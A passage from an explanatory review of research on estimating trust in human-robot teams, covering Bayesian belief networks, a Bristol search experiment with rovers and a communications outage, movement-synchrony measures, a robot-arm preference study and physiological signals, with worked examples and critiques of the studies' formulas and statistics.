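Hunt and colleagues propose that each team member hold a Bayesian belief network to combine recorded and inferred information. The network is a graph of linked variables whose probabilities change as evidence arrives. Each variable is a node with a few possible states, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. Each node's conditional probability table gives the chance of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it.

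The method comes from earlier work on teams of drones searching for forest fires. *Managing Distributed Situation Awareness in a Team of Agents* (Yusuf, 2022) gives a table for the chance that a fire is spreading, which is 100 per cent if both fire and fuel are present and zero otherwise. If there is a 50 per cent chance of fire and, independently, an 80 per cent chance of fuel, the network gives a 40 per cent chance that fire is spreading.

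A network for a rover could have a node for whether the rover reads a tag, with arrows leading to it from two other nodes, one for smoke and one for whether the camera works. Suppose that a working camera reads 95 per cent of tags in clear air and 60 per cent in smoke, and that a broken one reads none. If the camera has a 90 per cent chance of working and the corridor has a 50 per cent chance of being smoky, the rover has about a 70 per cent chance of getting a reading. The network can also be used to infer the cause of a missing reading. If no reading arrives, the chance of smoke rises from 50 to 76 per cent and the chance of a broken camera from 10 to 33 per cent. Smoke is still the more likely cause, so a teammate should be slow to conclude that the rover is unreliable.

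This structure greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, but a network in which no node has more than two arrows pointing at it needs at most 40 probabilities. The tables grow quickly if designers add more arrows. For a node that depends on three others with five states each, someone has to fill in 125 rows.

(Textbooks usually call the node at the start of an arrow the parent. Hunt and colleagues describe the parent's probabilities as depending on its children, so anyone building the network from the paper should check which way each table runs.)

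### Increments chosen by experts

Hunt and colleagues give this rule as an example of how to update a state's probability after each event in the mission:

P(Rᵢ) = P(Rᵢ₋₁) + f(w_c)

P(Rᵢ₋₁) is the probability before event i, P(Rᵢ) is the probability after it, and f(w_c) is the amount added or subtracted, which experts set for the context c (the time, the place and the opportunity to act). In the paper's example, a goal has two tasks, A and B, weighted 9:1. Completing task A adds 90 points, which raises the "achieved" state from 0 to 90 per cent.

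This works as a progress bar, but it doesn't measure the probability of success. Suppose task A is scanning the tags in a room and task B is getting the results to the coordinator. If a failing radio gives the report a 20 per cent chance of getting through, the goal has a 20 per cent chance of success after task A, however much of the work is done.

The rule also needs limits. If the goal had started at 50 per cent, adding 90 would give 140. Hunt and colleagues say that the function lowers the other states so that the total stays at 100 per cent, but they don't say how. A programmer might cap the result at 100, making success certain, or divide 140 by the new total of 190, which gives 74 per cent. A rover using the first version wouldn't go back to check the goal, while one using the second might.

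Adding an expert's fixed increment is not Bayesian updating, even with limits. In a Bayesian update, the size of the change depends on how much more likely the evidence is under one state than under another. A fixed increment reflects that comparison only if the expert made it when choosing the number.

Yusuf uses a running average, which works better. A drone starts with a 50 per cent belief that fire is present, which counts as one observation. A sensor report of fire raises this to (0.5 × 1 + 1) ÷ 2, or 75 per cent, and a second report of fire raises it to (0.75 × 2 + 1) ÷ 3, or 83 per cent. The beliefs always add up to 100 per cent, and each new report changes them less than the one before. Trust scores built from counts of successes and failures work in much the same way.

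A running average is good for estimating how often something happens, but not for estimating the probability that a fixed fact is true. If a rover answers 70 per cent of calls, its average settles near 70 per cent, which is a good estimate of the chance that it will answer the next one. Now suppose a sensor reports whether there is a fire, and is right 70 per cent of the time whether or not there is one. If there is a fire, the average also settles near 70 per cent, even though a Bayesian observer would be practically certain of the fire after a hundred reports. The running average therefore suits the question "Is this rover cooperative?" if cooperativeness is only a habit of answering calls, but not if it is a fixed fact about the rover.

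Yusuf also lets a report from a reliable source raise a belief straight to 100 per cent, and Hunt and colleagues suggest the same for a reliable sensor. This is risky in a network that otherwise uses Bayes' rule, because no later evidence can lower a probability of exactly 100 per cent, so one mistaken report from a trusted source would fix the belief permanently. Capping the belief at 99 per cent would avoid this with little downside.

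### An unanswered call

Suppose the searcher has no idea whether a rover is cooperative, so she starts at 0.5. She calls it and gets no answer. A cooperative rover would leave a call unanswered with probability 0.1, perhaps because it was busy, and an uncooperative one with probability 0.7. Bayes' rule gives her new estimate:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) ÷ P(B)

Here A is "the rover is cooperative" and B is "the call goes unanswered". P(A | B) means the probability of A given that B has happened. The chance that the rover is cooperative and silent is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The chance that it is uncooperative and silent is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. The total probability of silence is 0.40, so her estimate that the rover is cooperative falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 0.125.

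If she knows the radio is down, silence is equally likely from either kind of rover, so it is not evidence about cooperation and her estimate stays at 0.5.

The formula that Hunt and colleagues print for predicting states contains a mistake. It reads P(A) = P(A ∩ B) ÷ P(A | B), where P(A ∩ B) is the chance that A and B are both true. With the searcher's figures, the right-hand side is 0.05 ÷ 0.125, or 0.40, which is the probability of silence, P(B), whereas P(A) is 0.5. The correct relation is P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) ÷ P(B), which leads to Bayes' rule. The mistake doesn't undermine the idea of using a belief network, and standard software would do the calculation correctly, but a programmer who copied the printed formula would get wrong estimates.

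Usually the searcher won't know whether the radio works. A belief network can handle this with a separate node for the radio. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that it is down for the whole period, in which case no call gets an answer. The estimates then depend heavily on how she treats repeated silence:

| Unanswered calls | Chance rover is cooperative, if radio certainly works | Chance rover is cooperative, if radio may be down | Chance radio is down |
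|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

With the radio node, further silence mostly lowers the estimate of the radio. By the third call the estimate of the rover has even risen slightly, because a dead radio explains three silences in a row better than an uncooperative rover does. Without the node, the same three silences make the rover look almost certainly uncooperative.

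Some people reason more like the version without the node. In the experiment in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, half the participants lost contact with both rovers for three minutes. One participant first suspected a signal problem, but began to wonder about the rovers' integrity after it had happened "three or four times". Others thought the rovers were being selfish or had something more important to do. These reactions were partly understandable, because the tablet warned of a possible communications problem only at first. Each later call brought up the message "Robot is unavailable", which reads more like a refusal than a fault.

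The outage also distorted the experimenters' simple stand-ins for the elements of trust. They treated a high number of messages from a person to a rover as a possible sign of low predictability. Participants who lost contact sent about 18 messages to one rover and 17 to the other, compared with about 7 and 5 when communications worked. The higher counts did reflect uncertainty, but it came from the communications link, not the rovers' decisions.

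The same participants scanned more tags on their own, 6.4 on average compared with 5.3. The experimenters assumed that individual points suggest lower integrity, so a rover applying the measure would have rated people's integrity lower because they kept working while it was out of contact.

### Two networks for each robot

Webb and Hunt propose two belief networks for each robot, because a rover that only scores its teammates has no estimate of what they think of it. A "trust-out" network estimates how far the robot can trust each teammate, and a "trust-in" network estimates how far each teammate trusts the robot. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, call the first kind of estimate artificial trust. The second is an estimate of natural trust when the teammate is a person.

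A rover's trust in the searcher and her trust in the rover need different evidence. If she breaks a safety regulation, the rover might lower its trust in her, but the breach is little evidence of how much she trusts the rover. To estimate her trust, Webb and Hunt suggest checking whether she delegates fewer tasks to the rover, watches it more closely, overrides it more often, keeps further away or sounds frustrated. Most of these signs have other possible causes. She may watch a rover closely because the room is dangerous, so a trust-in network needs a node for danger, just as the earlier example needed one for the radio.

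In the search team, each rover would keep three estimates of its trust in others and three of their trust in it, making twelve for the two rovers. Two of the twelve hardly need inferring, since Webb and Hunt expect nearby agents to share their estimates and each rover can request the other's score.

Many of the signals that feed these networks, such as distance or how closely two members' movements match, are continuous. The networks Webb and Hunt describe use separate states, so a programmer has to set cut-off points. Yusuf did this with wind speed, putting speeds over 4 and up to 6 metres per second in "medium" and those over 6 and up to 8 in "high". Winds of 5.9 and 6.1 then fall into different states, while 6.1 and 7.9 count as the same. This loss of detail is tolerable if the cut-offs match real changes in what a member should do, but it can be serious otherwise.

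Webb and Hunt suggest measuring a team's cohesion by the average degree of its communication network, which is the average number of teammates each member is in contact with. They would call the network of a team of five "sparse" if this average is below 1.5. Each link between two members adds one to both of their counts, so the average is twice the number of links divided by five. Three links give 1.2 and four give 1.6, so a sparse network has at most three links.

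But five members need at least four links to stay connected, even if they can relay messages for one another. Every "sparse" network has therefore already split into separate groups, so that label comes too late to warn of declining cohesion.

It can also fail to appear when it should. If four members are all in contact with one another and the fifth has lost touch with everyone, there are six links, an average of 2.4 per member. The network would not count as sparse, even though one person is alone in the building. Webb and Hunt offer 1.5 only as an illustration, but the example shows that a cut-off that sounds reasonable can miss the most important event. A team could instead check whether every member can still reach every other.

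### Where the numbers come from

Experts have to supply many of the weights and starting values, at least until the team has enough data to learn from. Yusuf shows a fairly orderly way to do this. Ten people with experience of forest fires compared four fuel types in pairs, picking the more critical one each time. Yusuf then converted their choices into weights of 0.28 for trees, 0.19 for shrubs, 0.16 for grasses and −0.05 for non-combustible material. The order is sensible, but a negative number cannot be a probability, so these weights need rescaling before they go into a table.

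People would find it harder to compare "skipped a tag" with "ignored a call" as signs of poor integrity. Fire experts can draw on knowledge of what burns, but views on integrity depend partly on values. Two fire services might give the same rover different weights, and therefore different levels of trust in the same searcher, without either being wrong.

The alternative is to learn from data. In *Formalizing distributed situation awareness in multi-agent networks*, Yusuf and Baber (2022) used expectation maximization, a method that fills in missing values with the current best guesses, re-estimates the probabilities from the completed data and repeats. They report that a network can adapt this way even with limited information, and they assessed it by how accurately it predicted events and filled gaps in the record. For trust, Webb and Hunt suggest using surveys and interviews to help review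 the estimates after a mission, and changing the weight of each kind of evidence.

Nobody can check a teammate's integrity directly, the way somebody can go and see whether there was a fire. If the searcher ignored a rover's warning, the log may show that she entered the room anyway, but not whether she was reckless or had seen for herself that it was safe. Reviewers might ask her, but her answer in a debrief after an accident would not be very reliable. Predictability should be easier to learn, since the team can compare forecasts of a member's actions with what the member then does.

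### Counting the same evidence twice

Webb and Hunt also want to use indirect evidence from teammates. If the searcher trusts the coordinator and the coordinator trusts a rover, their system can calculate a "recommended" level of trust between the searcher and the rover. It then uses this value alongside direct experience in later estimates. This could help when two members have never worked together.

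A recommendation may contain evidence that its recipient already has. Suppose one rover calls another and gets no answer, so it lowers its estimate of the probability that the other is cooperative from 0.5 to 0.125. It reports the silence to the coordinator, who lowers her own estimate. The system then sends her lowered estimate to the first rover as a recommendation. If the rover treats this as a separate observation of equal strength, its estimate falls to 0.02. The rover has then counted one missed call twice, and it would count it a third time if the loop repeated.

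The usual protection is to track the source of each piece of evidence. The shared log makes this possible because every entry has an agent and a time, but the recommendation would have to include those details, which a single trust score passed from one member to another leaves out.

Evidence can also overlap without gossip. A rover that loses power will miss calls, fall behind its teammates and fail to scan tags. A network with an arrow from "trustworthy" to each of these signs, but no node for the battery, would count one flat battery as three reasons for distrust.

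### Goals that are not on the list

A belief network can only assign probabilities to the states its designers gave it. If a rover's possible goals are "mark hazards" and "build the map", their probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent even when the rover is doing something else. A rover that stopped to help an injured stranger would look like one that was building the map very inefficiently.

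Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested how people react when a robot acts on a goal they can't see. In a computer game, 38 participants fought fires with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because it was helping someone else leave the building, and came back after 30 seconds. Half the participants saw only the message "I'm busy." Their average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 on a scale from 1 to 10. They had no way to tell that the robot had done what most people would want.

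An "other" state would help a network avoid the same mistake, especially if a high probability for it led a robot to ask its teammate what was happening. The other participants in the game were given the reason with the refusal, but their trust still fell at first, from 7.95 to 4.74, though it recovered better later. A trust-in network that modeled people as perfect Bayesians would probably have predicted a much smaller initial drop. Hunt and colleagues say they do not assume human reasoning can be reduced to a belief network. A robot that uses one to estimate people's trust still needs tables that match how people react, and only experiments with people can provide them.

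Other researchers have tested narrower models. Vinanzi and colleagues reviewed 101 studies from 2013 to 2023 that experimentally tested mathematical models of trust. Several of these models use Bayesian networks. One estimates a person's trust in a robot during simulated patrols, and its designers compared it with other models. In another study, a robot used Bayesian networks to recognise a human partner who was trying to trick it. These results make the general method credible, but they don't validate the combination of capability, predictability, integrity and reputation that Hunt and colleagues propose.

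Published evidence for that combination is still missing. Hunt and colleagues planned an experiment in which members would say at intervals whether each teammate seemed to be pursuing a selfish goal or a team one, and the network's estimates could have been compared with their answers. The experiment with two rovers collected logs, surveys and interviews, but its published analysis does not test the network. The University of Bristol's record of the project, which finished on 31 January 2026, lists that experiment and one earlier paper, neither of which tests it. The list is incomplete, since it omits the firefighting game, but the game didn't test the network either. Webb and Hunt's 2026 chapter still presents the paired networks as part of an outline and calls for more research on the measures they would use as inputs.

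## Signs of trust in behaviour and movement

The inputs to a robot's trust-in network, such as delegation, overrides and distance, would be proxy measures, which are observable things that researchers take as signs of trust. To use them, somebody has to infer from the searcher's actions how much she trusts the rover.

### From an action to an attitude

Delegation seems the most natural sign of trust, since a person who hands over a task is relying on a teammate to do it, but it also depends on the person's confidence in themselves. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a long-standing model in which people tend to delegate when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves. Suppose the searcher gives a rover a 70 per cent chance of reading a tag and herself 80 per cent, so she reads it herself. Smoke then lowers her estimates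 to 60 per cent for the rover and 50 per cent for herself, so she hands the next tag over. A rover that measured trust by counting delegations would record an increase, even though her trust in it had fallen.

*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* says that trust and reliance generally rise together, but that workload, risk and the environment also affect whether people rely on a machine. The link may be weak. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In an experiment described in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, an automated adviser became more reliable for one group of participants and less reliable for another. Both groups adjusted how much they depended on its advice, but neither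 reported a change in trust. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship between trust and reliance and several that did not, including one whose experimenters coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

A yes-or-no decision to rely on a machine also doesn't show how close the decision was. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that one person may rely on a machine they consider very trustworthy and another on one they consider barely trustworthy, and their behaviour will look the same.

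Few interventions and quick decisions don't always show that a person trusts a robot. Webb and Hunt suggest that heavy reliance on a robot with few interventions may indicate strong trust, and that quick decisions may too. But a searcher busy with a casualty will also leave the rover alone, and she may decide quickly only because she has no time.

Two signs of lower trust on Webb and Hunt's list, closer monitoring and greater distance, can conflict in a smoky corridor. If the searcher doubts a rover's reading, she may have to walk up to the rover to check it. A network that used both signs would then treat her checking as evidence of lower trust and her approach as evidence of higher trust.

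Gaze is a form of monitoring, so researchers usually assume that people who look at a machine more often or for longer trust it less. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* adds that a glance counts only when trust is relevant at that moment, so looking at a rover to avoid tripping over it does not count. Attempts to infer trust from the pattern of eye movements have given inconsistent results. Webb and Hunt write that people may fix their gaze for longer either when they feel secure or when they feel uncertain, so a rover can infer little about trust from the length of a gaze.

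Repeated calls are ambiguous too. The searcher may call again because she doubts the rover will come, or because she is fairly sure it will come once it hears her. Someone who had given up on the rover would probably stop calling it.

### The Bristol search experiment

*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* reports an experiment that recorded several of these signs alongside questionnaire scores. It ran for four days in December 2023 in a former department store in Bristol. The experimenters recruited 20 members of the public from the floor below, plus a police officer and a firefighter. Fifteen of the 22 had no experience with robots and the rest had little. Each participant imagined being a firefighter checking a building for gas leaks after a fire. They searched a space of about 12 by 18 metres with two identical rovers, one carrying a red flag and the other a blue one.

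The rovers appeared to be autonomous, but two experimenters were driving them remotely, a setup known as a "Wizard of Oz" design. Nobody voiced suspicion of this in the interviews afterwards. The design let the experimenters control what the rovers did. But because the rovers made no trust judgements of their own, the experiment is only about people's trust in robots.

Participants had to find ten codes and scan them with a tablet. Five showed a safe valve and earned one point each. The other five showed a damaged pipe, with an instruction to call a robot. The chosen rover then drove over and pointed its camera at a second code near the floor for ten seconds, which earned five points. Participants couldn't tell the two kinds of code apart until they scanned them. When not called, the rovers drove round the edge of the room in opposite directions.

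For half the participants, communications worked throughout. For the other half, they failed between the third and sixth minutes, and the rovers carried on along their routes and ignored any calls. Everyone filled in Schaefer's 14-item scale before and after the search, with two extra items on whether the robots "have integrity" and "act as part of the team". The averages were:

| Measure | Full communications | Three-minute outage |
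|---|---|---|
| Trust after the search | 81.1% | 60.5% |
| Messages to blue rover | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Messages to red rover | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| Joint scans with blue rover | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Joint scans with red rover | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Individual scans | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

After the search, trust differed between the groups by a statistically significant amount. Within the outage group, trust fell from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, but this drop was not significant (p = 0.22, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 22 per cent of the time if there were no real effect). This may be partly because the experimenters compared all 44 ratings as if they came from 44 people, although each of the 22 participants gave two. A test that paired each person's ratings would usually be better at detecting a change.

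Scores on the two extra items changed significantly for the worse in the outage group relative to the other group. People who lost contact therefore came to think less of the rovers' integrity, even though the rovers had no goals of their own and were following a script.

### Whether the signs tracked trust

Joint scans were the closest thing to delegation in this experiment. Participants completed an average of 4.9 out of five with full communications and 4.4 with the outage, which was not a significant difference. This is not very surprising, because participants had no other way to do the task. The experimenters had told them not to scan the low codes themselves, so anyone who refused to use a rover gave up five points. The group with full communications also completed nearly every available joint scan, so the measure could not have shown much extra trust in that group.

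Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024) analysed the same experiment in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* and suggest letting future participants choose between delegating a subtask and doing it themselves. That would be a better test of trust, although the choice would still depend partly on participants' self-confidence.

The outage group sent far more messages than the other group, but the outage itself raised the count, as the earlier discussion of communication failures showed. The longer search explains only a little of the difference, because the outage group sent about 4.2 messages a minute and the other group about 2.0. When a call failed, the most common first response was to try the other robot, so one unmet need for help could easily produce two or more messages. Counting only the messages sent after communications returned would be more informative, since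 both groups had working radios by then.

Both groups averaged more than five individual scans, although there were only five individual codes, so some participants must have scanned a code twice or the count must include codes that turned out to need a robot. During the outage, a participant who found a damaged pipe had to leave it and may well have scanned it again on returning. The extra scans would then be a side effect of the outage, not evidence of selfishness. The outage group also had more time, and its rate of individual scans was slightly lower, at about 0.76 a minute compared with 0.85 for the other group.

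Distance was a weak sign of trust in this experiment. Participants stayed significantly closer to the blue rover in both conditions and did more joint scans with it, but 14 of the 22 said that they mainly chose whichever robot was nearer. The two rovers were identical, and calling the nearer one does not require any more trust in it. The blue rover was nearer largely because of how the experiment began. The two codes in the practice demonstration lay anticlockwise from the starting point, participants tended to start by scanning them again, and the blue rover was the one that went anticlockwise.

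Still, distance may affect trust even if it is a poor measure of it. One participant said they trusted the blue rover more because it followed along and worked as part of the team. Being close could also reduce trust. During the outage, another participant had to wait for the red rover to come round while the blue one sat close by and did not help.

The reported statistics also have a small problem. A comparison of two groups of 11 people has 20 degrees of freedom, the number of participants minus one for each group average. The experimenters report 21, which would be right for 23 participants or for a test that treated all 22 as a single group. If the test statistics themselves are correct, this makes little difference. With 20 degrees of freedom, the difference in individual scans has a p-value of about 0.03 and the difference in time about 0.02, so both remain significant. If the statistics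 came from the wrong kind of test, recalculating them would require the original data.

### How participants explained the silence

The interviewers asked participants which element of trust mattered most. Most chose capability, and predictability came second. About a quarter, or five or six people, chose integrity, while many others questioned whether the word applied to robots. Those who put integrity first worried that a robot's goals might not match people's, and that they could not simply talk to it. Participants could evidently use all three ideas to discuss a rover, although the interviewers had suggested them.

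The participants who lost contact attributed the same silence to very different causes, including a fault, selfishness and more important work. Some found the rovers "rude", and one was annoyed because "I'm in charge" and the rovers were ignoring an instruction. These differences make it hard for a robot to infer trust from behaviour. A participant who stops calling and carries on alone may believe the rover is busy with something important, or may have decided it is useless, and the log would look the same in both cases.

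Participants also perceived differences between the robots that did not exist. One said that the blue rover was "almost like half the speed of the red one", though the two had the same hardware and moved at much the same speed. People can apparently trust two identical robots differently on very little evidence. The questionnaire could not detect such differences in trust because its questions covered the robots together.

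Some participants trusted the rovers for reasons unrelated to the search. One assumed that the university would not have used the rovers unless it had confidence in them, and another trusted the engineers who had built them. A rover that started measuring trust when the mission began would detect the effects of these beliefs but not their source. Someone whose confidence comes from the university's reputation may react differently to a fault than someone who has watched the rover work for an hour.

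After communications returned, some participants went back to using the rovers without fully trusting them. One called this "half trust". Another said they relied on technology but were not sure they would call it trust. A count of joint scans would not show this lack of full trust.

### Measuring whether a person and a robot move alike

Webb and colleagues looked for a sign of trust in how people and rovers moved. They expected that a person who worked well with a rover would come to share its patterns of speeding up and slowing down, and that a loss of trust would disrupt these shared patterns. Tracking beacons on the rovers and the participants' hard hats let the experimenters record each person's and rover's speed over time.

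To compare the series, they used cross-approximate entropy. According to Jamin and Humeau-Heurtier (2019), in *(Multiscale) Cross-Entropy Methods*, Pincus and Singer developed this method to measure how far two time series are out of step. The calculation works as follows:

1. Rescale each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This allows a slow rover's pattern to match that of a faster person.
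2. Choose a run length, m, and a tolerance, r. For every run of m consecutive values in the first series, find what share of the runs in the second series match it to within r at every point.
3. Take the logarithm of each share and average the results.
4. Do the same for runs of m + 1 values.
5. Subtract the second average from the first.

The result is near zero if runs that match for m steps also tend to match for one more, because the two averages are then close together. It is higher if the matches tend to end at the next step.

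Suppose a person alternates between slow (1) and fast (2), giving the series 1 2 1 2 1 2, and a rover does exactly the same. Let m be 1 and accept only exact matches. Each of the person's six values matches half of the rover's values, so the first average is the natural logarithm of 0.5, or −0.693. The person's series contains five pairs, which are 12, 21, 12, 21 and 12. Three of the rover's five pairs are 12 and two are 21, so the shares are 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, and the average of their logarithms is −0.673. The cross-approximate entropy is −0.693 − (−0.673), or −0.02. (It comes out just below zero because the series is so short.)

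The result for two other rovers is more surprising:

| Rover's speeds | Cross-approximate entropy with 1 2 1 2 1 2 | Moments when both have the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 1 2 1 2 | −0.02 | 6 of 6 |
| 2 1 2 1 2 1 | 0.06 | 0 of 6 |
| 1 1 2 2 1 2 | 0.50 | 4 of 6 |

The rover in the second row is always slow when the person is fast, but it scores almost as well as the rover that copies the person exactly, because the method looks for a matching pattern at any time in the other series. Webb and colleagues call low values synchronisation, but a low value does not mean that the person and the rover moved at the same moment. That might be acceptable in a team, since two members who take turns going through a doorway are coordinating well, but an experimenter needs to know whether a low value reflects this kind of coordination or moving together.

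The method also has technical problems. Delgado-Bonal and Marshak (2019) warn in *Approximate Entropy and Sample Entropy* that the result can depend on which series comes first, and that it is undefined if any run has no match. Both problems appear in the third row of the table. If the rover's series comes first, its pair 11 has no match in the person's series, and the calculation fails because zero has no logarithm. For this reason, Jamin and Humeau-Heurtier consider the method poorly suited to short series.

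The choice of m and r can also change the findings. *Measuring Alterations of Spontaneous EEG Neural Coupling in Alzheimer's Disease* tried eight combinations on recordings of brain activity and found between 0 and 486 statistically significant connections, depending on the combination. Webb and colleagues do not report their values of m and r or the length of the stretches they compared, so nobody can repeat their calculation exactly. A related method, cross-sample entropy, at least gives the same answer whichever series comes first.

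### Movement and lost trust

Webb and colleagues considered only the periods when a rover was within two metres of the participant, roughly the distance at which people interact socially. For the outage group, they correlated the change in each person's cross-approximate entropy, from before the third minute to after the sixth, with the change in that person's trust score. They had tracking data for ten people in each condition.

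In the outage group, people whose movement became less like the blue rover's tended to lose more trust (correlation −0.65, p = 0.04). The correlation for the red rover was −0.42 (p = 0.23). With full communications, the correlations were 0.34 for the blue rover and 0.18 for the red, and neither was close to significant.

The result for the blue rover is interesting but uncertain. With ten people, a correlation of −0.65 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.91 to −0.03, so the true relationship could be very strong or almost absent. Webb and colleagues also calculated four correlations. If none of the relationships were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 19 per cent. A simple correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, which this result does not meet. With so few people, −0.65 and −0.42 are also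 too close to show that the blue rover mattered more than the red.

Each participant also had only one trust score for both rovers, so someone who lost trust only in the blue rover would have the same change in trust in both correlations. Webb and colleagues recognise this and recommend asking about each robot separately in future, as well as about the robots in general.

The tasks participants had left may explain part of the result. After the sixth minute, some in the outage group were going back for joint scans they had missed, which meant calling a rover and standing still while it scanned. This work, rather than distrust, could have changed their speeds. The other group is a poor comparison because its searches averaged only six and a quarter minutes, so Webb and colleagues had to split them at the third minute instead. They also point out that people may need time to regain their rhythm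 after a three-minute break, and that some may have lost trust in the communications link rather than in the rovers.

Webb and Hunt later proposed using movement as an early warning that trust is slipping when there has been no obvious mistake. The Bristol experiment cannot show that this would work, because it involved a very obvious failure and participants rated their trust only before and after the search. Their movement or their trust could have changed first. Webb and colleagues plan to collect repeated trust ratings, which would allow them to check.

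Movement is also limited as a shared metric because the distance between the searcher and a rover is the same for both of them. Distance alone cannot separate her trust in the rover from the rover's trust in her. If the distance grows, a trust-in network might classify this as the searcher avoiding the rover, when the rover has been keeping away from her.

### Preferences beside a robot arm

Movement is easier to study in a factory task, because the person stays in one place and repeats the same job. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) had 14 students and staff at an Italian research institute hold a beaker while a robot arm poured coarse salt into it. They told participants that the salt was a hazardous chemical.

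Each participant did this 16 times. An algorithm varied how long the arm took to reach the pouring position (5 to 10 seconds), how far it stayed from the person's body (52 to 65 centimetres) and how high it moved. From the second round on, the participant compared the new movement with the best one so far and chose the one that increased their trust more. This gave 15 choices per person and 210 in all.

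The researchers then tried to predict these choices from seven indicators. Five described the person:

- attention to the arm's gripper, estimated from the direction of the head
- attention to the task area, estimated in the same way
- how far the head moved from its starting position
- how closely the speed of the hand matched that of the gripper
- the delay between the arm's start and the person's

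The other two described the arm. "Predictability" was how smoothly it moved, and "legibility" was how gently its path curved. This meaning of predictability is much narrower than Hunt and colleagues' because a rover can move smoothly and still go to the wrong room. The researchers dropped the measure of attention to the gripper because it overlapped with attention to the task and contributed less to the predictions.

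Their measure of speed matching compares the hand and the gripper at the same moment. It rescales each speed to between 0 and 1, then subtracts the difference between the two from 1. On the toy series above, it would average 1 for the rover that copies the person, 0 for the rover that does the opposite and 0.67 for the third. Cross-approximate entropy ranks the last two in the reverse order. A team that wanted a rover to track "synchronisation" would therefore get different results depending on the formula.

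The best model combined three others and predicted 84.07 per cent of the choices correctly. Its area under the curve was 0.90. This means that if one case in which the person preferred the new movement and one in which they preferred the old were picked at random, the model would have a 90 per cent chance of scoring the first higher, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

It is debatable whether these choices measure trust. Campagna and colleagues acknowledge that the choices do not give an absolute level of trust. Someone frightened by both movements still has to choose one, and someone comfortable with both may pick the faster one. Campagna and colleagues also suggest that participants may have preferred quick, direct movements to smooth ones. A model like this could help an arm choose between two ways of pouring, but it could not show whether the person trusts the arm enough to let it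 pour at all.

Some of the indicators partly measure the arm's settings. Reaction time, for example, is the person's delay divided by the duration of the arm's movement. A one-second delay scores 0.2 if the movement takes five seconds and 0.1 if it takes ten, even though the person reacted the same way. The model could therefore learn which speeds people prefer without learning much about their body language.

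A more serious problem with the accuracy figure is that the test set apparently included artificial cases. Because 210 real cases are few for training a model, the researchers created 630 artificial ones by drawing random values for each indicator. They labelled each artificial case by a majority vote of the five most similar real cases, then created more cases to balance the two kinds of choice. They set aside 20 per cent of the data for testing. The accuracies they report for three of their models, 84.07, 80.97 and 80.09 per cent, match 190, 183 and 181 correct answers out of 226, but there were only 210 real cases. A model can do well on artificial cases by learning the labelling rule, so its accuracy on real choices alone could be quite different.

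The researchers also split the data by case rather than by person, so the same participant's choices could appear in both the training and test data. For a team of strangers, a more useful test would train the model on 13 people, measure how well it predicts the fourteenth, and repeat this for each person in turn.

Individual differences make that test important. Campagna and colleagues used SHAP values, which measure how much each of the model's inputs contributed to a prediction, and found that reaction time and attention to the task had the most influence. Across the whole group, people who paid less attention to the task under a new movement generally preferred that movement, perhaps because they felt less need to watch. Participant 14 fitted this pattern, but participant 6 tended to prefer the new movement when paying more attention. A robot that applied the group pattern to participant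 6 would have drawn the wrong conclusion from that person's attention.

Closer matching of speeds and more head movement generally went with a preference for the new movement, whereas people who moved less or froze tended to prefer the old one. The speed result fits the idea behind the Bristol analysis. Smoother motion and gentler curves did not consistently help. However, SHAP values explain how the model reaches its predictions, and any faults in the data also affect them. Leaving out the artificial cases gave similar but less distinct patterns.

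### Heart, skin, brain and eyes

Other researchers estimate trust from physiological signals. *PPTP* (2025) combined heart, skin and muscle signals with a measure of how well the person and robot were performing on construction tasks. Its model sorted trust into three levels with over 80 per cent accuracy and into seven levels with 74.3 per cent. These are good results, but they depend partly on the performance measure. Even without physiological signals, a robot may be able to predict that people trust it less after a bad run.

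Electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain signals through electrodes on the scalp, could track trust from moment to moment without interrupting the task. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, participants wore an EEG headset while supervising a simulated robot arm placing equipment on the International Space Station. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* applies a different kind of model to a space-related task. EEG suits operators at a screen better than searchers climbing over rubble, whose movements would disturb the recording.

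*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes physiological sensors as unobtrusive and combines their readings with behaviour such as gaze and button clicks. Webb and Hunt call this kind of measurement invasive and think it unlikely to be available in teams that form at short notice. The disagreement is mostly about the setting. An operator at a desk may soon forget a sensor, but a volunteer who joins a rescue will probably not be wearing one, and nobody will have time to adjust a model to their normal readings.

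Even with perfect sensors, the signals would have causes other than trust. *Feedback modalities in human-cobot collaboration* notes that researchers also use variation in the time between heartbeats to assess workload, stress and arousal. Webb and Hunt cite research suggesting that people who trust a machine more show a smaller rise in heart rate when it is involved in an accident. In the same chapter, they also suggest using heart rate to judge how dangerous the surroundings are. In a burning building, a rover that detected a rise in the searcher's pulse would have to estimate how much of it was due to the fire and how much to the rover itself. Her pulse would also be of little use for deciding how far the rover should trust her, because it indicates more about how she feels than about whether she will do what the team needs.

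## Trust scores from counted successes and failures

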